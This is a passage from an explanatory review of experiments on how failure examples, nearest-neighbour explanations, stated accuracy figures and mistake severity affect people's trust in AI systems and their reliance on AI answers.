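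Puppart and Aru find the rise in under-reliance hard to explain. They consider whether seeing the failures made students averse to ChatGPT in general, but object that students would then have rejected more wrong answers too. However, a sample of 36 students is too small to rule out general aversion. Judging by the reported variation between students, the lesson could have changed the acceptance of wrong answers by anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. A fall as large as the one for right answers is well within that range.

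The content of the lesson suggests a simpler explanation. The lesson told students that ChatGPT may get even simple maths and logic problems wrong, and one of its seven examples of failure was on a puzzle from the same competition archive as the eight test puzzles. This gave students good reason to doubt ChatGPT's answers in the test. But the reason applied equally to all eight puzzles, so it could not help them tell the four wrong answers from the four right ones. The lesson also warned that ChatGPT's errors are unpredictable, which is another reason for general doubt.

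The lesson's most practical advice was to ask the same question several times and have ChatGPT explain its reasoning, but students could not do either in the test because they were looking at screenshots. Pupils in the two-hour workshop by Clerc and colleagues, however, practised skills they could then use in the test. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading Puppart and Aru's text. The researchers excluded five others who had read it in under 30 seconds, so the remaining students were probably more diligent than the average reader.

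Students who had read the lesson reported knowing more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that they may already have known about the limitations. If so, the failures would have reminded students of what they knew rather than corrected a belief that ChatGPT is always right.

The researchers also link over-reliance to fast thinking, because students who spent longer on ChatGPT's wrong answers were less likely to accept them. However, students who spent longer on its right answers were also less likely to accept those, so extra time was associated with rejecting ChatGPT's answers in general.

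Other short texts have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru do not say whether that text included concrete failures. They also note that most earlier experiments used simulated AI systems and that people may trust ChatGPT differently.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

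In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied people with far more training. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

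It is unclear whether the physicians saw concrete failures during their training. DecenTrialz's online listing of the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, states that the course had to include hands-on practice in evaluating content. That practice probably involved some wrong answers, but neither the listing nor the paper's abstract mentions any.

About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them:

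| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences account for other variables, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

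Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong recommendations reduce accuracy by causing automation bias, even in physicians trained to use AI. Under the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), a larger gap between the groups would likewise count as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the comparison group had correct recommendations for all six cases, which may have raised its scores. A physician in the other group who recognised and ignored every error would still have lacked that help in three cases, and might have scored lower as a result. Some of the gap may therefore come from this missing help, and without a group that worked unaided, the trial can't show how much came from physicians following bad advice.

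The trial also does not show whether the training worked, because every participant had completed it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same faulty recommendations to physicians who had not been trained. They would also need to measure how often each group rejected correct recommendations, since the school students' lesson led them to reject more of these.

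## Similar examples shown beside a prediction

A tutorial works only if users remember the system's mistakes and notice when a new case resembles one. Software can do this matching for them by showing, with each answer, the past cases it treats as most similar and their true labels. Researchers call this an example-based explanation and call the retrieved cases nearest neighbours. Some displays also include the AI's answers to those cases. If one of these answers was wrong, the user sees a failure example while deciding.

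### How the choice of neighbours changes the picture

Suppose an AI predicts that a photographer aged 41, who works 45 hours a week, earns more than $50,000 a year. In fact, the photographer earns less. To find neighbours, the system needs a measure of similarity, and a common one is the Euclidean distance:

d = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

The x values describe the new case, and the y values describe a past one. Each occupation has its own column, which is 1 if the person has that job and 0 if not. Two people with different jobs therefore differ by 1 in two columns, which adds 2 to the sum under the root.

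| Past case | Sum for age, hours and job | AI's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, 41, 45 hours | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | Above | Above |
| Accountant, 42, 45 hours | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | Above | Above |
| Photographer, 38, 49 hours | 9 + 16 + 0 = 25 | Above | Below |
| Photographer, 47, 45 hours | 36 + 0 + 0 = 36 | Above | Above |

A system that shows the two nearest neighbours would show the engineer and the accountant. Both earn more than $50,000 and the AI was right about both, so its wrong answer about the photographer looks well supported. If the system gave more weight to occupation, it would show the two photographers instead. Their true labels differ, and the AI has already been wrong about one of them, so the user has good reason to doubt the answer.

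In this example, an age gap of five years adds 25 to the sum, while a completely different job adds only 2. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on loan requests and showed users three neighbours with the AI's predictions. It used a standardised distance, which puts all the columns on a common scale. Standardising keeps age from dominating the distance, but it does not account for occupation mattering more than age. Microsoft's design guidance on example-based explanations lists using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users as a common pitfall.

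### Explaining a failed guess

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested example drawings on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people sketch an object and a program tries to recognise it. The drawings came from the program's training data. Normative explanations showed other people's drawings of the intended object, such as an avocado. Comparative explanations showed drawings of other objects that looked like the user's sketch.

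When the program failed to recognise a sketch, people who saw normative explanations felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Comparative explanations did not always improve people's opinion of the program, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations.

The experiment measured how well people felt they understood the program and how capable they thought it was. It could not measure reliance, because users knew what they had drawn and had no decision to make. The example drawings also did not show the program's errors, although each user had just seen it fail on their sketch.

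### Examples of advice that proved right

Feeling that you understand something may have little to do with actually understanding it. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Evaluating XAI*. They asked healthy people to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and to choose whether to take more or less insulin than usual, with advice from a fictitious system. One group saw a rule with each piece of advice, such as a temperature above which the advice would change. Another saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved right and one where different advice had proved right. A third group saw no explanation.

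In the first experiment, 45 people practised on 18 situations, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor behind it. Rules helped people name the factor, but examples did not, and neither significantly affected how well people predicted the advice. People's ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to how well they predicted (r = −0.007).

The second experiment, with 45 other people, came closer to measuring reliance. The system was wrong a third of the time, and participants learned during practice whether each decision had been right. In the 30 test decisions, people followed the advice more often when they saw examples (p < 0.001) or rules (p = 0.049) than when they saw no explanation, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

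This result shows that the examples were persuasive, but the researchers did not report agreement with right and wrong advice separately. Accuracy rose slightly, if anything, so at least half of the additional agreement was probably with right advice, since each extra agreement adds a correct decision when the advice is right and removes one when it is wrong.

The examples showed only past advice that had proved right, leaving out the failures that would have been most useful. The system's errors had a pattern because some of its thresholds were slightly off. For instance, a higher dose was needed above 26 °C, but the system applied this rule only above 31 °C. An example of wrong advice on a 28 °C day would have pointed to the problem. Without such examples, participants had to work out the pattern from the feedback during practice.

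### Examples that include the AI's mistakes

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) did show the AI's mistakes. Half of the 26 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's occupations from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI's answer, thinking aloud. The AI was wrong on six of the 16, a higher error rate than usual for these models.

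For eight of the cases, participants saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with its true label and the AI's answer. For the other eight, they saw a feature-based explanation, which used bars or highlighted words to show how much each detail had counted towards the answer. The researchers measured correct reliance. They did not report RAIR and RSR by name, but their figures provide them:

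| | Income: features | Income: examples | Biographies: features | Biographies: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 61.1% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 60.6% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| RAIR | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| RSR | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

With examples, people were more accurate than they had been alone and more accurate than the AI, which was right on 62.5% of the cases. They kept more of their own right answers than with feature-based explanations but switched to slightly fewer of the AI's right answers. Some of the gain came from cases where the AI and the person's first answer were both wrong, which neither ratio covers. People reached the right answer in 10 of 40 such cases with examples and in 3 of 47 with feature-based explanations.

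The improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07), and Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the examples and how much from the answer itself. Participants were also unusual users, since most had often worked with machine learning tools or considered themselves experts, and thinking aloud probably made them pay closer attention.

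The recordings suggest three ways in which people's intuition led them to override the AI. Some had a strong feeling about the outcome. One participant believed that truck drivers are well paid and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others disagreed with how the AI seemed to treat a detail, such as age. The third way was to notice a sign that the AI was unreliable, and the neighbours supplied the clearest one. Adding up the counts for both tasks shows how much it mattered:

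| AI's answers on the two neighbours | AI wrong on the new case | Person right in the end | AI right on the new case | Person right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) | 93 | 87 (94%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) | 0 | – |

When the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, it was also wrong about the new case every time, and people nearly always answered correctly. On the income task, following the AI except in these cases would have given 78 correct decisions out of 104, while participants made 74.

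The AI was wrong in 22 of the 59 cases with one wrong neighbour (37%), almost exactly its error rate over all the cases, so one wrong neighbour was not a sign that the prediction was wrong. People still reacted to it. When they had started out wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in 21 of 27 cases if both neighbours were right, but in only 5 of 15 if one was wrong. A single failure example therefore seems to have caused under-reliance, though the numbers are small.

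For 33 of the AI's 78 wrong answers, people saw neighbours that the AI had classified correctly, and they avoided the error in only nine of those 33. Drawing the neighbours from the training data may have made this more common, because models usually do better on cases they have learned from than on new ones. Neighbours from cases the AI had not trained on would give users a fairer view of its errors.

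Chen and colleagues expect examples to especially help people who know little about the task, because noticing two wrong neighbours takes no expertise. They cite the five participants with the lowest unaided accuracy, who improved from 43.8% to 52.5%. This gain of about nine points is smaller than the average gain of about 11. The researchers also chose these five for their low scores, which would probably have risen somewhat anyway.

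Participants' preferences poorly predicted their performance. Eleven people preferred feature-based explanations, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature-based explanations did better with examples.

In an earlier experiment, Wang and Yin (2021) found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature-based explanations. Like the insulin experiment, it used only examples that the AI had classified correctly, as Chen and colleagues point out. One example also always came from a different class and may not have closely resembled the new case. These results fit the idea that neighbours help mainly by exposing the AI's errors, but the experiments differed in many other ways. A direct test would show all participants the same neighbours but hide the AI's past answers from half of the participants.

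### Similar cases or typical ones

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 participants in total, in which people who saw examples rated an image classifier's errors as more correct than people who did not. These ratings don't show how often anyone would have acted on the classifier's answers.

Different examples can make the same errors easier to spot. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge whether an AI had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. The AI had misread half of the 36 digits. Everyone saw three examples of the digit the AI had named. One group saw the closest matches to the new image, while the other saw typical examples that were less similar to it.

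| | Closest matches | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged the AI right or wrong | 65% | 70% |
| Rated correctness of the AI's errors (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of its right answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Seconds per image | 15.7 | 12.9 |

When an AI misreads an odd-looking 4 as a 6, the 4 will resemble the oddest 6s in the training data. The mistake looks reasonable beside those 6s but stands out beside typical ones. Seeing typical examples helped people detect errors without making them doubt correct answers, and it saved time.

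All the examples came from the class the AI had predicted, so their labels never conflicted, and none showed the AI's past mistakes. Participants could still detect errors by comparing shapes by eye. A user can't check an income prediction this way, so examples of typical high earners would probably help less.

Cabitza (2024) describes a display that avoids one-sided neighbours by showing similar cases for each possible answer. For the photographer, it would show some similar people who earn more than $50,000 and some who earn less. The user then has to compare the two groups, which takes more effort. The display also shows disagreement even when nearly all similar cases have the same answer. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, by Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an interface for heart traces that addresses this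 by showing both individual neighbours and a summary of the whole group.

### Past errors on similar cases, shown as a rate

The strongest recent experiment on retrieving an AI's past errors showed users only a summary of this kind, not individual mistakes. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people to judge whether Californians earned more than $80,000. The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be right or wrong. The tree sorted the Californians into groups, and participants saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". This resembles Cabrera's notes on kinds of case, except that every case had a figure and no description of the group.

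| | Accuracy over 40 decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| Told that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| AI's confidence in each answer | 82.5% |
| AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

People who saw the AI's accuracy for similar individuals did 2.5 points better than people who saw only its answers, though judging by the standard errors, the true difference could be between about −1 and +6. They did significantly better than people without an AI, but that comparison is less fair because it includes the benefit of the AI's answers and the researchers recruited the group without an AI separately. Users did at least as well with an ordinary confidence score, which needs no record of past errors.

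The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these eight so that the displayed accuracy was below the AI's average in four and above it in the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who also saw the accuracy figure were less likely to follow the AI in the first four cases and more likely to follow it in the other four. So people used the figure, but in these cases it helped only when it was below average. The second model detected errors with 66% accuracy on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%, so misleading figures would also be common in practice.

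*Engaging with AI* (2025) also tested a display of the AI's past performance. The paper suggests this probably led people to rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) shows two similar examples beside each prediction, with the true label and the AI's answer for each. But its participants are language models prompted to reason step by step. Researchers can use this method to compare displays cheaply before recruiting anyone, but it can't show whether busy people would read the examples.

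### In advance or on the spot

When similar examples appear beside a prediction, users don't have to remember the model's failures and match them to new cases. The examples are also easier to keep up to date than a lesson. When developers replace a model, they can run the new one on the stored cases and show its answers, whereas users who took a lesson on the old model have to unlearn it.

Reading the neighbours adds time to every case. If a lesson takes 15 minutes and reading the neighbours takes ten seconds per case, the neighbours take more time in total after 90 cases. In the traffic-light task, people decided faster after lessons but more slowly with on-screen recommendations alone.

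Users would spend most of this time reading neighbours that give no clear warning. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI had been wrong about both neighbours for 29% of its errors. If the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and that share stays the same, users would read 200 neighbours to get about six clear warnings. Software could save nearly all of that time by showing neighbours only when the AI had been wrong about both. But users might then assume that answers without a warning were correct, although about 14 of the 20 errors would be among them.

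Examples shown beside a prediction also depend on the system's measure of similarity, while people who have taken a lesson can use their own. A user who has learned that the AI overrates photographers' incomes will remember this even when the system shows an engineer and an accountant as similar cases. The system can always find a nearest case, even if it is very different from the new one. It also needs past cases with known answers, which a bank may have for loans but a chatbot rarely has for its users' questions.

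The two methods could work together. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. People shown neighbours seem to need, among other things, help interpreting them. A short lesson could teach users that two wrong neighbours are a strong warning and one is not, provided the developer has checked that this holds for the system.

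## What people infer from a failure they have seen

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people grew doubtful after seeing one wrong neighbour, although the AI was no more likely than usual to be wrong. A failure example in a document can mislead readers in the same way. It may change their beliefs about how often the AI fails, which other tasks it fails on, and whether other AI systems fail too. Readers may generalise well, extending the example only to cases where the AI is weak, or they may anchor on it, so that one vivid mistake affects all their later judgments. Experiments have found both, depending on the belief and on the failure people saw.

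### Counting failures that someone selected

Suppose a reader expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in 8 attempts out of 10. The AI is actually right 90% of the time. Its documentation contains eight worked examples, six failures and two successes. A reader who treats these as a random sample adds them to the ten attempts they had in mind:

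(8 + 2) ÷ (10 + 8) = 10/18 ≈ 56%

If this reader can answer 70% of questions correctly alone, they will now prefer their own answers to the AI's. They will get 70% right instead of the 90% they could have got by using the AI's answers, even though every example in the document was real.

The calculation would be sound if the eight examples were a random sample. An AI that is right half the time would produce six failures and two successes in about 11% of such samples, and an AI that is right 90% of the time would do so in about one of every 44,000. But a developer who has decided to print six failures and two successes can find them for either AI, given enough test cases. The page would look the same for both, so it isn't evidence of how often the AI fails, and the reader should stay at 80%. The reader could learn something about the failure rate from the examples only by knowing how long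 the developer had searched for them.

Stating the error rate would help a great deal. If the document adds that the AI got 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen test questions right, the reader's estimate becomes 908/1,010, or 90%. Even a reader who wrongly includes the eight examples gets 910/1,018, or 89%. This works only if readers give the figure as much weight as a sample of 1,000 warrants, and if their own questions resemble the test questions. The hotel-review tutorial, in which half the examples were errors, gave participants no such figure.

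### Stated and observed accuracy

People respond to a stated accuracy, but less once they have seen how the AI performs. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, people made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers gave some people no accuracy figure for the model and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier dates. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. After 20 dates, a screen showed people their own score and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

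Before seeing the scores, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than those who had read a lower figure or none. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched. After they saw the scores, it explained only 1.4%, though the effect was still significant. Paying some people ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

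A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. When the model got all of the first 20 dates right, people who had read the higher figure still switched more often. When it got only 11 right, the stated figure no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.515). People had good reason to disregard it, since a model that was 90% accurate on dates like these would score 11 or lower only about once in 17,000 tries.

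In a third experiment, 1,042 people saw the model score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 dates, then all saw the same predictions for the other 20. The score they saw affected how often they followed the model, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. The stated accuracy also had an effect, even among people who saw a score of 55%, perhaps because the two stated figures were further apart than in the second experiment.

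The participants never learned which predictions were wrong, so the experiments show how people combine two accuracy figures, not how they react to a specific failure. Still, readers who treat six printed failures as their own observation of the AI may give less weight to the stated accuracy, as the participants did after seeing the 55% score. A sentence explaining how the developer chose the examples might prevent this, but Yin and colleagues did not test one.

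He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies can make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding does not necessarily improve reliance or team performance. However, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affect people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in its predictions does.

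### Strengths first or weaknesses first

The order in which people see an AI's successes and failures can also affect what they conclude. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), participants checked whether kitchen staff were following a list of policies, using a tool that searched cooking videos for activities such as washing a carrot in a sink. Each policy exposed either a strength or a weakness of the tool. All participants worked through the same policies, but some saw the strengths first and others the weaknesses. Half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's answers.

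People who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors, but they understood its abilities more accurately. People who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated the tool. A developer who tested only users' beliefs would therefore open with the strengths, even though opening with the weaknesses led to better decisions.

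The hotel-review tutorial study gives the opposite advice, not to begin with an AI's weaknesses. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Participants in the kitchen study could watch a video to check whether someone had washed a carrot, so if they doubted the tool, they lost little more than time. Someone who doubts an AI's verdict on a hotel review has no comparable way to check it and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

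Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. Nourani and colleagues describe an earlier study of theirs in which a bad first impression significantly lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system. They also cite work by Kim and others, who found that early errors reduced reliance, while later errors reduced it only temporarily.

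### Late errors and severe errors

A more recent experiment found that late errors damage trust more than early ones. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine working in military security or as social media moderators. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. This mistake was either mild or severe, and it came on the first image, the last image or a random one. A comparison group saw no mistakes.

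Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 2.72 when the mistake on the last image was severe and 3.35 when it was mild. Individual groups differed significantly only in the military setting, where a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.74 to 0.91 points.

Freel and colleagues' evidence on timing is weaker than their conclusions suggest. The significant comparisons they list are with military groups that saw a mild mistake or none. None of them compares a severe mistake at the end with a severe mistake at the start, which would isolate the effect of timing. When they left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the overall effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047). Each of the 16 groups also had only about 23 people.

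People gave their ratings straight after the last image, when a final mistake was still fresh. If that is why the mistake had such a strong effect, the effect of an example in a document may fade before the reader starts using the AI. The experiment also measured trust, not reliance, so it can't show whether anyone would have made worse decisions.

One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This reaction is sensible and not necessarily biased. An AI that makes a $1,000 mistake in 2% of cases costs its users an average of $20 per case, while one that makes a $10 mistake in 10% of cases costs them $1. Users should be more careful with the first AI, even though it fails less often. They go wrong only if they infer from a mistake's severity that the AI makes many mistakes. A trust rating can't show whether a user expects severe mistakes or frequent ones.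 Developers have good reason to choose severe failures for their documents, and an error rate beside each one would help readers distinguish severity from frequency.

### Mistakes made with confidence

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured how a run of AI failures affects users' trust in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned the result.

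Normally the simulated AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. For some participants, the researchers inserted a run of wrong answers with confidence of 70% or more after the tenth question, then returned the AI to normal.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgments, last 20 questions | Earnings from question 19 on |
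|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | $2.07 |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | $1.88 |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | $1.93 |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | $1.58 |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | $1.47 |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | $1.18 |

A single confidently wrong answer had no significant effect on bets (p = 0.24), but five lowered them by an estimated 1.4 cents. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five were again telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones almost as well as people who had seen none, but they were still more cautious, betting about a fifth less.

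The caution was costly but understandable. People had learned that high confidence meant a right answer, then lost money by acting on it, and they had no way of knowing that the researchers had switched the fault off. The reverse fault, in which the AI gave right answers with low confidence, lowered bets less but also reduced people's earnings.

Reading about confident mistakes may have a weaker effect than losing money on five of them in a row. But the difference between the two faults suggests that a failure example should include any confidence level the AI stated. A wrong answer given with 30% confidence is a reason to take low confidence seriously, whereas readers who see one given with 95% confidence have reason to doubt the figure.

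### From one question to another

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested whether distrust spreads from one topic to another. They mixed maths questions with trivia and inserted confidently wrong answers in only one of the two. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents on that topic and 0.53 cents on the other. People distinguished between the topics, but more than half of the drop carried over to the one without the inserted mistakes.

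A single answer usually has much less effect. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles.

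For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. In Mozannar and colleagues' teaching model, this means that the region to which people apply a single answer is usually small. To find pairs that did change people's estimates, the researchers trained the language model BERT on the answers collected so far and used it to pick pairs likely to have an effect.

BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to change their estimate of a model's ability after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. Over 10,000 random question pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people are likely to revise their view of whether a model can answer a complex chemistry question if they see it fail a basic question about colour, but probably not if they see it get the colour question right. People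 would reason the same way about a student, since someone who can't do the easy work is unlikely to manage the hard work.

People's generalisations were fairly predictable. BERT compared pairs of questions in which the first answer changed people's minds about the second question with pairs in which it did not, and ranked them correctly 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple rule based on whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task was correct 69% of the time. Before publishing a failure example, developers could use such a predictor to estimate which other questions readers will apply it to.

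But predictable generalisations can still be wrong. Llama-2 70B, a language model from 2023, correctly tracked footballers' positions through a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical problem. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

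Vafa and colleagues show how such inferences can make a better model less useful. One model can answer only arithmetic questions. A second can also answer questions on multivariable calculus, but not on simpler single-variable calculus. Users of the first may correctly conclude that it can do only arithmetic. Users of the second may assume that it can do all mathematics and accept its wrong answers on single-variable calculus. Showing them a failure on single-variable calculus would help if they concluded only that the model was unreliable there. If they concluded that it was bad at all calculus, they would also reject its correct answers to multivariable questions.

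Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight real models. For users willing to rely on a model when they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the worst model scored 0.466. For users who required 99% certainty, GPT-4 scored lowest. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. However, the eight scores at the 99% threshold were all between 0.379 and 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking is weak evidence.

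*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found a broader kind of generalisation in a dataset of people's expectations about themselves, other people and AI agents. People expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. They may therefore learn from several failures that an AI is worse than they thought without learning where it is worse. Participants in the GPT-3.5 lessons made a related mistake when they misapplied descriptions of some subjects to questions on others.

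### Mistakes that look foolish

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation of which failures people find most telling. They argue that people judge what is hard for an AI partly by what is hard for humans, and call this "human projection":

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the user correctly judges how hard a problem is for the AI, and at 1 they assume it is as hard for the AI as it is for people. If a problem has a difficulty of 10 for people and 50 for the AI, a user with a λ of 0.75 will put its difficulty for the AI at 20, so an AI failure on it will surprise them.

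When an AI fails at a task people find easy, the mistake seems to reveal more about the AI than it does. Suppose a strong student fails 5% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 30% and 70%. The weak student is six times as likely to fail an easy problem but only 2.3 times as likely to fail a hard one, so it is right to judge students more severely for easy mistakes. This reasoning doesn't hold for an AI if the tasks it fails are not the ones people find hard. ChatGPT, for example, passed a business-school exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

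To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. It got 82% right, and its accuracy was unrelated to how many people got a problem wrong. The researchers paid 911 people for accurate predictions of its answers. These participants expected it to succeed on about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

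Participants also saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised their prediction for another. A failure lowered their expectations modestly more when the problem was easy for people. The researchers estimated that the drop was about 5 percentage points larger after a failure on a problem 9% of people got wrong than after one on a problem 77% got wrong. Difficulty made a larger difference after successes, about 13 points between the easiest and hardest problems.

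The researchers' field experiment comes closest to showing readers failure examples in a document. It used real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. The researchers paired conversations in which users asked the same question in different words and received equally useless answers, one more reasonable than the other. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is bizarre.

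Of 905 parents and expectant parents, 451 saw the more reasonable errors and 454 the less reasonable ones.

| | More reasonable errors | Less reasonable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot afterwards | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust also fell 75% further after the less reasonable errors. The evidence for the difference in the choice of link is good (p = 0.005), but the difference in later use rests on only about 15 people against six. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so strange errors turned people away from a chatbot that would usually have helped them.

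Foolish mistakes make convenient examples because readers need no expertise to see that they are wrong, but they are also the mistakes most likely to make readers underestimate the AI. The parents only decided whether to use the chatbot, not which of its answers to believe, so the experiment does not show that foolish examples worsen reliance decisions.

Foolish mistakes may not always have this effect. In the bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues, whether the AI had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. This may be because participants saw ten attempts and paid more attention to the number of failures than to the kind.

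### When more experience does not correct the belief

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people stop projecting once they have seen more of the AI's record. The 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Blue problems were easy for people, who got 78% of them right, and green problems were hard, with 23% right. The AI got 66% of each kind right. The best policy was to give blue problems to a person and green ones to the AI. If the two kinds were equally common, this would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for giving every problem to the AI.

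For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For the others, the researchers presented it as a "black box" without human features. At the end, 34% of the chatbot group and 15% of the black-box group chose the AI for both kinds of problem. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the chatbot group and 73% of the black-box group (p = 0.046).

Many people inferred from the AI's success on hard problems that it must also be better on easy ones, even though they had seen the results. Projection led them to rely on the AI too much, the reverse of its effect on the parents. A document that shows only impressive successes could also cause over-reliance, which is a reason to include ordinary failures. The experiment also suggests that how a document describes an AI may matter, as well as which examples it includes. A developer who writes that the assistant "got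 confused" invites readers to judge the mistake as they would a person's.

### When developers infer the pattern

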